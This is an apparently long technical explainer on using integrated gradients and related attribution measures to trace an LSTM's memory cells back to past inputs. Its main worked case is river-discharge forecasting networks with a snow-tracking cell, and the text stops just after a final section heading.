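# Integrated gradients for tracing a recurrent network's internal units back to past inputs

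## Recurrent memory and the integrated gradients method

A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it combines the new input with its state, a fixed-size set of numbers, to compute the state it passes to the next step. Each output depends on earlier inputs only through the state, as *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) points out about current designs. If last month's rain affects a network's forecast of today's river level, the state contains some trace of that rain.

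*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that splits a number computed by a network into signed shares, one for each input. Researchers usually apply it to the network's output, but they can also apply it to one entry of a recurrent network's state. The shares then show how much each past input contributed to that part of the network's memory.

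### What an LSTM's memory cell holds

Most of the work on this use of integrated gradients concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from the 1990s. Earlier recurrent networks were hard to train on long sequences because the error signal that training sends backwards through the steps shrank to almost nothing over many steps. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024), from the group of LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, names the two ideas that overcame this problem: a memory cell that changes by addition, and gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that multiply whatever passes through them.

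The standard equations, in the form that Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, use for river forecasting, are these:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
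$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and the $W$, $U$ and $b$ terms are weights learned in training and fixed afterwards. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. Both $c$ and $h$ start at zero.

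The first three lines define the gates. The input gate $i_t$ scales what goes into each memory cell, the forget gate $f_t$ scales how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ scales how much of the cell's content passes to the rest of the network. The fourth line defines the candidate value $g_t$, which is the new content that could be added to the cell. The fifth line computes the cell state $c_t$ as the candidate times the input gate, plus the old cell state times the forget gate. The last line computes the hidden state $h_t$ by squashing the cell state and multiplying it by the output gate. The hidden state feeds the output and, at the next step, all the gates.

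Suppose a cell's state is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.8. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2. With an output gate of 0.5, the rest of the network receives 0.5 × tanh(2.2), or about 0.49.

The original LSTM design had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, write that later researchers added it so that the network could reset its own state. They compared eight LSTM variants over 5,400 training runs and found that the most critical parts were the forget gate and the function that squashes the cell state before output.

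### The question, and a tempting wrong answer

After a trained LSTM has processed a sequence up to step $t$, one of its memory cells might hold the value 2.2. Which inputs, at which past steps, gave it that value?

The cell equation seems to contain the answer already. Substituting it into itself, step after step back to the start, gives

$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Big( \prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r \Big) \odot i_s \odot g_s$$

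So the cell is a sum of past writes, each scaled down by every later forget gate. The term for step $s$ could be called the contribution of the input at step $s$.

The term for step $s$ doesn't depend only on the input at that step. The write $i_s \odot g_s$ also depends on $h_{s-1}$, and so on all earlier inputs, while the forget gates that preserved the write depend on later ones. An input that wrote nothing to the cell may still matter a great deal, because it kept a forget gate near 1 and so preserved an older write. The expansion shows when content entered the cell, which is useful, but an attribution has to go back to the inputs.

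*NeuralHydrology* (Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues, 2019) forecasts a river's discharge from 365 days of weather, with five measurements a day. For each of the network's ten memory cells, integrated gradients gives 1,825 signed numbers, one for each measurement.

### Why a single gradient misleads

The natural first tool is the gradient $\partial F / \partial x_i$, the rate at which a function $F$ changes when the input $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount and all other inputs stay fixed. It measures the local sensitivity of $F$ to $x_i$. In a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient of $x_i$, and multiplying it by the value of $x_i$ gives exactly what that input adds to the result. People therefore tried multiplying the gradient by the input in neural networks too.

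Gradient times input fails when the function saturates, meaning that it flattens out. For example, suppose $F(x) = \tanh(x)$, and we compare $x = 3$ with $x = 0$, where the function is zero. Since there is only one input, its attribution should be the full value, $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. But the curve is almost flat at 3, where its gradient is $1 - \tanh^2(3)$, or about 0.0099. Gradient times input is therefore only 0.03, about 3 percent of the value.

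The gradient correctly shows that a small change to $x$ at that point would have almost no effect, but it doesn't show how the value got there.

This happens in large networks too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the method's inventors on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, describes an image classifier that scored a photograph 0.999961 for "fireboat". Gradient times input, summed over the whole image, came to 0.000046. When the researchers scaled the image's brightness from black to full strength, the score jumped at low brightness and had flattened out by about a fifth of the original intensity, so the gradient at the original image didn't reflect the jump.

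Saturation can cause the same problem at several points in an LSTM. The candidate values and the readings of the cell state pass through tanh, and the three gates pass through $\sigma$. Both functions flatten at both ends. A forget gate at 0.999 barely responds to small changes in its inputs, even though those inputs may be the whole reason the memory survived.

### The integrated gradients formula

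If the gradient at the end of the journey is uninformative, one can collect gradients along the way. Choose a baseline $x'$, a reference input to compare the actual input $x$ against. Draw a straight line between them, so that the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves from baseline to input as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The integrated gradient for input $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

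The first factor is how far the input moved from its baseline value, so an input that equals its baseline gets zero attribution, whatever its gradient. The second factor, the integral, is the average gradient for that input over the path. The formula resembles gradient times input, but it uses this average instead of the gradient at the actual input, and the change from baseline instead of the raw value.

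Back to tanh, with $x = 3$ and baseline 0. The gradients along the path look like this:

| $\alpha$ | Point on the path | Gradient of tanh there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.597 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.181 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.010 |

Plain gradient times input uses only the bottom row. The average over the whole path is 0.332, and 3 × 0.332 = 0.995, the full value. No numerical luck is involved, since the integral of a function's slope is the function's rise:

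$$3 \int_0^1 \big(1 - \tanh^2(3\alpha)\big) \, d\alpha = \tanh(3) - \tanh(0) = 0.995$$

When there is more than one input, the method divides the credit among them, and the shares can be positive or negative. In a toy case, a memory cell with all its gates fully open adds two inputs, 4 at the first step and −1 at the second, and the target is the tanh of the total. As the inputs are scaled up from zero, the total rises from 0 to 3, and the average gradient for both inputs is 0.332. The first input therefore gets 4 × 0.332 = 1.33 and the second gets −0.33, which sum to the target's value of 0.995 before rounding. The first input's share is larger than the target's value because the second input's share is negative.

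### Completeness

That the shares add up is a general property of the method, and its name is completeness: the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the function's value at the actual input minus its value at the baseline. The proof takes two lines. The chain rule gives the rate at which $F$ changes along the path, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

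$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) \, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which allows for the sharp corners in many image networks. An LSTM has no corners because its equations contain only sums, products, $\sigma$ and tanh, which are all smooth.

Completeness is useful because it rules out failures like the fireboat example, where the attributions leave out nearly the whole score. But it fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how that sum is divided among the inputs. A path that changed the inputs one after another instead of all together would also satisfy completeness, but would generally give different attributions. The method's inventors defended their choice of path with a set of axioms, though Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed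 in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that one of the uniqueness claims in that defence is false as stated.

The formula predates deep learning. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it matches a cost-sharing rule from economics that goes back to Aumann and Shapley's work of 1974. For example, several towns might build one water system whose cost $F$ depends on how much water each town demands. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, all the demands grow in proportion from zero to their full size, and each town pays the marginal cost of its own demand along the way, so that the payments add up to the total cost of the system.

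Lundstrom and colleagues explain that cost-sharing theory assumes zero demand costs nothing and extra demand never lowers the cost, so nobody's share is negative. Neither condition holds for a memory cell. More sunshine may lower the cell's value, so an input's share can be negative. The cell's value on the baseline sequence, $F(x')$, may also be far from zero, so it must be subtracted from the total.

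### From the output to any internal unit

The formula and the proof apply even when $F$ is not the network's output. The 2017 paper defines attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a label, but states completeness for any real-valued function. It also applies the method to a recurrent network, an LSTM-based translation system, attributing the probability of each German output token to the English input words. The probability of "morgen", for instance, is attributed mostly to "morning". The memory cells between input and output take part in the calculation, but the paper does not attribute their values to the input words.

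One can ask, because a memory cell is a function of the input sequence too. The weights are fixed and the initial state is zero, so once the inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ are given, everything inside the network up to step $t$ follows. Cell number $j$ at step $t$ is a perfectly good $F$. In their river study Kratzert and colleagues simply define $F$ as "the neuron of interest" and apply the formula to a cell whose value tracked the snow lying in the river's basin. Written out for a sequence, the attribution to feature $k$ of the input at step $s$ is

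$$A_{s,k} = (x_{s,k} - x'_{s,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial c_t^{(j)}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{s,k}} \, d\alpha$$

The baseline $x'$ is now a whole sequence, and all the steps move along the path together, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every input on every day is halfway between its baseline value and its actual one. The attributions over all steps and features sum to the cell's value on the actual sequence minus its value on the baseline sequence. The baseline value of the cell is rarely zero, even for an all-zero baseline sequence, because the bias terms $b$ still contribute to the gates and the candidate. The choice of baseline therefore determines the difference that the attributions explain.

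This also addresses the problem with the expanded sum of writes. The gradient $\partial c_t^{(j)} / \partial x_{s,k}$ includes every path from that input to that cell: through the candidate it helped to write, the gates it changed at its own step, and the later gates it changed through the hidden state. An input that wrote nothing but kept a forget gate open can now receive credit. Inputs after step $t$ get exactly zero, since the cell does not depend on them in a unidirectional network.

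The question also applies to models other than LSTMs. The transformer, which accesses stored past tokens directly instead of compressing them into a state, overtook the LSTM in language modelling after 2017, but recurrent states have since returned to large language models in two related families, state-space models and linear attention. Both use the basic update $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, which resembles the LSTM's cell equation, with $A_t$ in the role of the forget gate. *KDA+* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, a linear-attention layer from the Chinese lab Moonshot, whose state is a matrix with a separate decay factor between 0 and 1 for each key channel.

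These layers are now common. Of the 101 language-model designs that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka had catalogued by September 2026, 15 have linear-attention layers of this kind and another seven have state-space or LSTM-derived ones, according to his *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The recurrent states of these layers also influence the models' answers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave such models a small dictionary and a question about one entry. When they replaced the recurrent state of one group of layers with the state from a prompt that asked about a different entry, the model's answer changed to match the transplanted state.

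An entry in one of these matrices is a function of the whole token sequence, just as an LSTM's memory cell is, so the formula applies unchanged, with each token's vector in place of $x_s$. A new complication is that most of these models mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers, so a token's influence may reach a recurrent state through a lower attention layer as well as through recurrence. The attribution counts both routes without separating them.

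## What the method showed in a river-forecasting network

In 2019 Kratzert and colleagues trained LSTMs to forecast the flow of two American rivers, then used integrated gradients to find which days of weather had contributed to the value of one memory cell. Rivers suit this method because hydrologists already know roughly which past weather matters to a forecast. Snow that falls in December may not reach the river until May, and some rain soaks into the ground and comes out weeks later. Conventional hydrological models have a separate variable for each of these stores of water. An LSTM has only unlabelled memory cells and learns from weather and discharge alone, so if one of its cells rises and falls like a snowpack, the network learned that behaviour in training.

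### Two rivers and ten memory cells

Each river had its own very small network, with a single LSTM layer of 10 memory cells followed by an output layer that turned the last hidden state into one number, the discharge on the final day. By the equations in the previous section, each network had 651 weights. The five daily weather measurements were precipitation, solar radiation, minimum temperature, maximum temperature and vapour pressure, each averaged over the river's basin (the area that drains into it).

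The records covered about 33 years. The networks trained on the first 15 years, and a quarter of the rest was used to pick the final version of each network. The remaining 13 or so years were used for the test scores and all the experiments.

| | Snowy basin (Clearwater River) | Snow-free basin (Little River) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of precipitation that falls below 0°C | 56% | 0% |
| Area | 3,357 km² | 105 km² |
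| Validation score | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Test score | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The scores are Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies, an established measure of accuracy in hydrology:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_m^t - Q_o^t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_o^t - \bar{Q}_o)^2}$$

Here $Q_m^t$ is the forecast discharge on day $t$, $Q_o^t$ is the observed discharge, and $\bar{Q}_o$ is the average of the observations. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that gives the average every day scores 0. A score of 0.76 means the squared errors total 24 percent of those from that constant forecast. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a constant forecast is easy to beat on a river with strong seasons. Kratzert and colleagues call scores above 0.7 reasonably good. In the two years they plot for the snowy basin, the network fitted the flow well in one and underestimated it in the other.

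To compute the attributions, they averaged the gradient over 1,000 evenly spaced points on the path from the baseline, a sequence of zeros, to the actual input. They had rescaled each input by its mean and standard deviation in the training years, so a zero stands for average weather, not for a dry day or 0°C. Inputs near their average therefore get small attributions. The same pattern appears in the tests on a three-variable chaotic system in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026).

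### How many past days matter for the forecast

Kratzert and colleagues first analyzed the network's output. For each day of the test period, they computed the 1,825 attributions for that day's forecast and added up the five for each day of weather, which gave 365 daily totals. Starting from the oldest day, they then looked for the first day, $n$, whose total differed from the previous day's by more than 0.002. The number of "time steps of influence" is $365 - n$, so if the first such jump comes on day 220, the forecast has 145 days of influence.

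The network's output is discharge measured in standard deviations, so the threshold is 0.2 percent of one standard deviation. The researchers chose it empirically to keep noise in the attributions from counting as influence. Another threshold could give different day counts.

In the snowy basin, the median reach was below 10 to 20 days from mid-July to late October. It climbed through the winter, held at 140 to 150 days from about 10 April to 9 June, and then fell sharply. In the snow-free basin, it was 10 to 15 days from late June to early October. It rose through the wet season to a peak of about 120 days, then fell more gradually than in the snowy basin, with larger differences between years.

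The winter rise in the snowy basin is the most convincing result. Counting back 145 days from 10 April gives mid-November, a few weeks after snow starts to build up there. The forecast at the start of the melt therefore depends on most of the winter's weather, even though the network received no snow data.

The plateau fits less well with Kratzert and colleagues' interpretation that the network uses information from the entire winter during the main melt. Because the reach stays at 145 days, its starting point moves forward with the date, and by 9 June it extends back only to mid-January. To include November's weather in June, the reach would have had to keep growing to about 205 days. Perhaps the early snow had melted by then, or its share had fallen below the threshold, but the day count can't distinguish between these possibilities.

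I'm also wary of the summer result, or rather of how easily an explanation comes to hand.

In both basins, the forecasts depended on the shortest span of past inputs in the dry season, which Kratzert and colleagues attribute to evaporation and to flow that depends on recent showers. But about 66 percent of the snowy river's flow is baseflow, which comes mainly from groundwater, so one could equally have expected its summer forecasts to depend on inputs from further back.

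In *Exploring different explainable artificial intelligence algorithms applied to a LSTM*, presented in 2023, Ley, Bormann and Casper used six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to measure how many days back inputs influenced an LSTM's forecasts for the Ems, a lowland German river with a large share of baseflow. This period was short in the wet spring and grew through the dry summer and autumn. All six methods gave a comparable seasonal pattern but disagreed on the number of days. Both teams found their results hydrologically reasonable, and both may be right, since the rivers differ. But agreement with hydrology is a weak test if both a short and a long summer memory can pass it.

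### Cells that track snow and soil water

Kratzert and colleagues next looked for memory cells that behave like stores of water. The data set has no measurements of such stores, so they used simulated values from an established hydrological model, SAC-SMA, coupled with the snow model Snow-17. They took three quantities from the simulation: the water held in the snowpack, the moisture in the upper soil, and the deeper storage that supplies baseflow. For every test sample, they correlated each cell's values over the year with each of these quantities, then averaged the correlations over all samples.

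Several cells in each network had average correlations above 0.5 with both the upper and the deeper soil store. In the snowy basin's network, some cells also tracked the snowpack, cell 4 most closely.

The correlations with the deeper store were much higher in the snow-free basin, even though baseflow makes up less of the river's flow there (44 percent, compared with 66 percent in the snowy basin). The researchers cannot explain this, and they concede that the correlations are hard to interpret in detail. They take the overlap between cells as a sign that the network has more cells than it needs.

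A correlation above 0.5 is easy to get with seasonal data. Two smooth yearly cycles of the same shape that peak a month apart have a correlation of cos 30°, or 0.87, over a full year. If they peak two months apart, the correlation is still 0.5. A cell that merely followed the seasons could therefore look like a snow cell if it peaked at about the right time, and the 2019 study reports no control for this.

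Snow-17 simulates the snowpack from precipitation and air temperature, which are also among the LSTM's inputs. A high correlation between the cell and this simulated snowpack shows that the cell resembles another model's calculation from similar weather data, but not how well either matches the snow on the ground.

### What drives the snow cell

Kratzert and colleagues then applied integrated gradients to cell 4 itself, using the cell's value on the last day of a sequence as the target. They plotted the attributions for one sample from the test period above a curve of the cell's value and the daily temperatures.

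Four of the five inputs noticeably influenced the cell: precipitation, solar radiation and the two temperatures. Precipitation had the largest positive attributions, while those of solar radiation were negative. All four mattered only on days when the temperature was around or below freezing. In October 1999, for example, the temperature dropped, the attributions appeared, and the cell's value began to rise. The value fell again as the weather warmed, especially once the daily minimum was above 0°C.

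Every share refers to the cell's value on the last day, so a visible share in October means that October's weather still affected the cell at the end of the sequence. The curve of the cell's value can't show this, since a cell may rise in October and then lose everything it gained. The correlation with simulated snow can't show it either, because it doesn't connect the cell to particular days of weather.

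The researchers interpret the signs as snow physics. Precipitation adds to the snowpack, and sunshine removes some of it by sublimation, the direct change from ice to vapour. This explanation fits precipitation, but they don't discuss a problem with it for solar radiation. The baseline is average sunshine, and sunshine in late autumn and winter is usually below average, so the change from baseline is negative. A negative share then requires a positive gradient, meaning that more sun would have raised the cell's value.

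If weak winter sun leaves the snow in place, its share should be positive. The sublimation explanation therefore works only for days sunnier than average, which in a northern basin come mostly in spring and summer. The researchers qualified this explanation with "possibly", and the link between the cell, precipitation and freezing temperatures doesn't depend on it.

### How much one snow cell can prove

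The researchers chose cell 4 because it was the best match for snow among ten candidates. Its attributions do not independently confirm that match, because a cell that rises with the simulated snowpack is likely to depend on cold, wet days in some way. The study does not include a comparison with a cell that has no particular relation to snow. If such a cell had shown the same shares for precipitation and temperature, the pattern would be weak evidence of snow storage.

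It also shows only one sample, although 13 years of daily forecasts provide more than 4,700. The plotted year may well be typical, but readers can't tell. The comparison with hydrology was visual, with no measure of how closely the attributions should match a real snowpack, so no result would clearly have counted as a failure. Kratzert and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their analysis as qualitative and the whole demonstration as an "indicative application study".

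The finding about cell 4 doesn't automatically carry over to a network that has to serve hundreds of rivers, which may organise its memory quite differently from one with ten cells and a single river. Hydrologists have since moved towards training one LSTM on hundreds of basins, and *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) cites an opinion paper titled *Never train a long short-term memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. The gain from training on more basins varies, and it was small for a snowy basin in Colorado. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an LSTM trained on that basin alone with a larger one trained on 532 basins. The Nash-Sutcliffe score rose only from 0.73 to 0.76, and the larger network overestimated the total flow by 30 percent.

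### Later work on what river networks remember

Later researchers kept studying the memory cells of river networks, but mostly with other methods. Ley and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the forecast rather than to a memory cell. It is hard to find a second published case of using integrated gradients to trace a river LSTM's memory cell back to its inputs, and cell 4 remains the main worked example.

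Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough study of the cells in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. They trained one LSTM on 669 British basins and examined all 64 of its memory cells together, because an LSTM need not keep its record of snow in a single cell. It could spread the information over several cells or store it as the difference between two.

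They therefore fitted a linear regression to predict a store of water from a weighted sum of all the cell values. The targets were soil moisture at four depths and the amount of snow, both from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of land conditions. The median correlation across basins was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the upper three soil layers and 0.77 for the deepest.

Snow was harder to detect because only 33 of the 669 basins get more than 5 percent of their precipitation as snow. When Lees and colleagues fitted the regression to all the basins, the weights shrank to zero and no snow signal appeared. The median correlation was 0.84 when they fitted it to only the 33 snowy basins. They equate this with 84 percent of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, or about 71 percent.

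They also ran the kind of control that the 2019 study lacked. In one version, they shifted the cell values by 180 days and refitted the regression, and the soil-moisture correlations fell to between 0.26 and 0.63. This is good evidence against a purely seasonal explanation. If the cells had held only a smooth yearly cycle, refitting could have flipped the signs of the weights and matched the soil moisture as well as before.

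In the other version, they paired each basin's soil moisture with the cell values of a different basin. The correlations fell only to between 0.68 and 0.76, probably because soils across Britain get wet and dry at similar times. So much of a high correlation can come from weather that neighbouring basins share.

The regression shows that one can read soil moisture and snow from the cells, but it does not show which days of weather produced the cells' values. Lees and colleagues did not use integrated gradients, though they suggest this kind of feature attribution for future work.

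Another group of studies changes the network so that its cells hold water by design. The mass-conserving LSTM, which Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, introduced, treats precipitation as a quantity that the network can move around but can neither create nor destroy:

$$m_t = R_t c_{t-1} + i_t x_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t$$

The entries of the input gate $i_t$ sum to 1, so they divide the day's precipitation $x_t$ among the cells without changing its total. The matrix $R_t$ moves stored water between cells, again without changing the total. The output gate $o_t$ then sets the fraction of each cell's water that leaves. Temperature and other inputs affect only the gates and the redistribution. At any time, the cells together contain the initial water plus all inflow minus all outflow.

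*Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics* (González Planet and Juez, 2026) compared the mass-conserving LSTM with the standard LSTM on four snowmelt-dominated basins in the Spanish Pyrenees. The mass-conserving network kept the volume of water consistent, while the standard network's simulated volumes differed substantially from the observed ones. The researchers then used wavelets, which break a time series down by time scale, to search the mass-conserving network for cells that track snow and evapotranspiration (water lost to the air from soil and plants).

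The snow cells had correlations above 0.5 with separate snow data in all four basins. The evapotranspiration cells reproduced the variability of the data, but their correlation over time was low. The conference abstract doesn't mention integrated gradients, and it reports the cell search only for the mass-conserving network. The snow result alone doesn't show that a mass-conserving network is easier to interpret, since the ordinary LSTM of 2019 also had snow cells with correlations above 0.5.

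A network that conserves water doesn't necessarily simulate snowpack realistically either. Wang and colleagues built a version that simulates water on a grid across their Colorado basin, and compared its cells with reference data using correlations and maps, not integrated gradients. The strictly conserving variant forecast the river well, scoring 0.76 at the basin's outlet, and its cells rose and fell much like soil moisture. But winter snow was its largest store of water, and the network removed it too early instead of holding it until the spring melt.

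Ley-Lützenkirchen (2025), in *Analysis of the predictive capacity of machine learning techniques*, found that the LSTM's internal states correlated with soil moisture in the Ems basin and that six attribution methods gave consistent seasonal patterns. However, when he ran climate projections through the LSTMs, using a temperature-based formula for evaporation, the models performed inadequately under conditions outside the historical range.

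## Choosing the unit and the question to ask about it

To explain an internal unit, one first has to specify which number to explain. "Cell 4" isn't specific enough, because the cell has a different value at every step, along with a hidden state and three gates. The number can also combine several cells. This choice can greatly change the attributions for the same input sequence.

The right method also depends on what one wants to know about the unit. Integrated gradients with the unit as $F$ shows only which inputs produced the unit's value. A related measure called conductance shows how much that value matters to the output, and influence paths show the route a signal takes through the network.

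### Cell state or hidden state

*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) points out that later layers receive only the hidden state. *Cells in Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) describes a cell's content as readable only while the output gate is open. While that gate is closed, a cell can hold a large value even though its hidden state is close to zero.

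For example, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on Wikipedia. To continue "the boy near the cars" with "greets" and not "greet", the network has to remember that the subject was singular, although a plural noun came later. One unit in the second layer stores a singular subject as a negative cell value and keeps it until the verb. In the scheme they describe, which the unit largely follows, the output gate opens when the network is about to predict the verb.

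Suppose the target is this unit at the word "near". The cell state already holds the subject's number, so its attributions should lead back to "boy". The hidden state is close to zero because the output gate is closed, so its attributions add up to little.

The individual shares of the hidden state may still be large. In a toy example, input $a$ writes to the cell, so $c = 2a$, and input $b$ closes the output gate, so $o = 1 - b$. (A real gate follows a curve, but a straight line keeps the arithmetic short.) The hidden state is then $h = (1-b)\tanh(2a)$. Both inputs are 1, with a baseline of 0.

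| Target | Value on baseline | Actual value | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state $c$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden state $h$ | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | −0.66 |

Halfway along the path, the gate is half open and the hidden state is 0.38, so both inputs affect it. Their attributions cancel by the end of the path. The hidden state's attributions describe a signal and its suppression, whereas the cell's describe only the signal. The cell state is the better target for studying what the network has stored, and the hidden state is better for studying what the rest of the network receives at that step.

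### Gates as targets

The target can also be a gate. If a cell kept its snow signal through a warm week in January, one might want to know which weather kept the forget gate open. The cell's own attributions include that effect, but they combine it with the effect of the inputs that created the signal.

Gate values need care as targets because small differences matter over many steps. A forget gate held at 0.99 keeps 37 percent of a memory after 100 steps, while one held at 0.999 keeps 90 percent. If the target is the gate's value, the attributions divide a change of only 0.009 among the inputs. The target can instead be the weighted sum that goes into $\sigma$, which rises from about 4.6 to 6.9 over the same change. Researchers often make the equivalent choice at the output, explaining a class score before the final squashing function instead of the resulting probability.

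### Sums and weighted directions

A network may also spread one quantity over many cells. The regression that Lees and colleagues fitted to British rivers, for example, reads soil moisture from a weighted sum of 64 cells. Such a weighted sum, or direction, is also a function of the inputs, so it can serve as the target:

$$F = \sum_j w_j\, c_t^{(j)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_{s,k}(F) = \sum_j w_j\, A_{s,k}\big(c_t^{(j)}\big)$$

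The attribution of the direction is the weighted sum of the cells' attributions. This property, called linearity, holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, and the same is true of integrals along the path. All the cells must share the same baseline and path, and the weights must stay fixed along the path.

If one day's rain contributes 0.8 to one cell and 0.6 to another, it contributes 0.2 to the difference between them. Rain can therefore dominate both cells but hardly affect a quantity that the network stores as their difference. Because the attributions of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the cells' attributions, one run on the sum replaces 64 separate runs. Cell attributions can't be added up this way for nonlinear combinations, such as the length of the state vector. Rescaling a cell's attributions doesn't give those of its hidden state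 either, because $h_t$ is a nonlinear function of $c_t$ and the output gate.

When there is no obvious direction to choose, each unit can be weighted by its own value on the actual input, with those weights held fixed, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) do in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*. The attributions then sum to the squared length of the state vector, minus a constant that depends on the baseline. They summarize what shaped the state as a whole, but strongly active units dominate the summary whether or not the output depends on them.

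There is some disagreement about whether single units deserve special treatment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Interpretability*, a post on applying integrated gradients between hidden layers, that hidden layers have no obvious preferred coordinates, so any structure that matters should not depend on them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the choice of coordinates made a large difference in a transformer, Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that could explain the model's choice of verb form. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they used the values to which the network applies a nonlinear function coordinate by coordinate, rather than the mixed values that come after.

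An LSTM applies its gates and its tanh to each memory cell separately, so by the same reasoning single cells are a sensible place to start. I'd still try a direction if no single cell matches the quantity of interest.

### How much the unit matters to the output

A memory cell can have large, clear attributions and no effect on the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance to measure that effect. From here on, $F$ is the network's output again, and $y$ is the internal unit. The conductance of $y$ for input $i$ is

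$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^y(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The formula is the same as for integrated gradients, except that it includes only the part of the gradient that passes through $y$. The factor $\partial y/\partial x_i$ is the unit's response to the input, and $\partial F/\partial y$ is the output's response to the unit. If either is zero along the whole path, so is the conductance. Summing over all inputs gives the unit's total conductance.

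Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the total has a simpler form:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The unit's value changes as the inputs move from their baseline to their actual values. At each small step, one multiplies the change in the unit by the output's sensitivity to the unit, then sums the products. This avoids computing a separate gradient for every input.

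*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) defines an older measure called internal influence. It averages $\partial F/\partial y$ over a chosen set of inputs, which can be the points on the path. It does not account for how much the unit changed.

A saturation example from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows the differences. A unit computes $y = 2x$, and the output equals $y$ until $y$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so the unit goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1.

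| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attribution of the unit's value to $x$ | 2 |
| Conductance of the unit | 1 |
| Internal influence of the unit | 0.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 |

The input accounts for all of the unit's value, but only half of that value affected the output. Gradient times activation, which multiplies the unit's final value by the output's gradient there, gives the unit a score of zero.

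Internal influence can also have the opposite sign from conductance. Suppose a unit computes $y = -x$ and the output equals $y$. Raising the input from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1, so the unit's conductance is −1, while its internal influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the positive sign undesirable. I agree when the goal is to divide up credit, but the positive sign is correct when the question is whether raising the unit would raise the output.

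Leino and colleagues mainly wanted to find the units that matter for a whole class of images, and their measure did this fairly well. In one test, they kept only the most influential units in one layer of an image classifier. The classifier then recognised 71 percent of chainsaw images, up from 14 percent, compared with 21 percent when they chose the units by activation. They picked the number of units that gave the best result, so the true gain is probably smaller.

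### The ablation evidence from 2018

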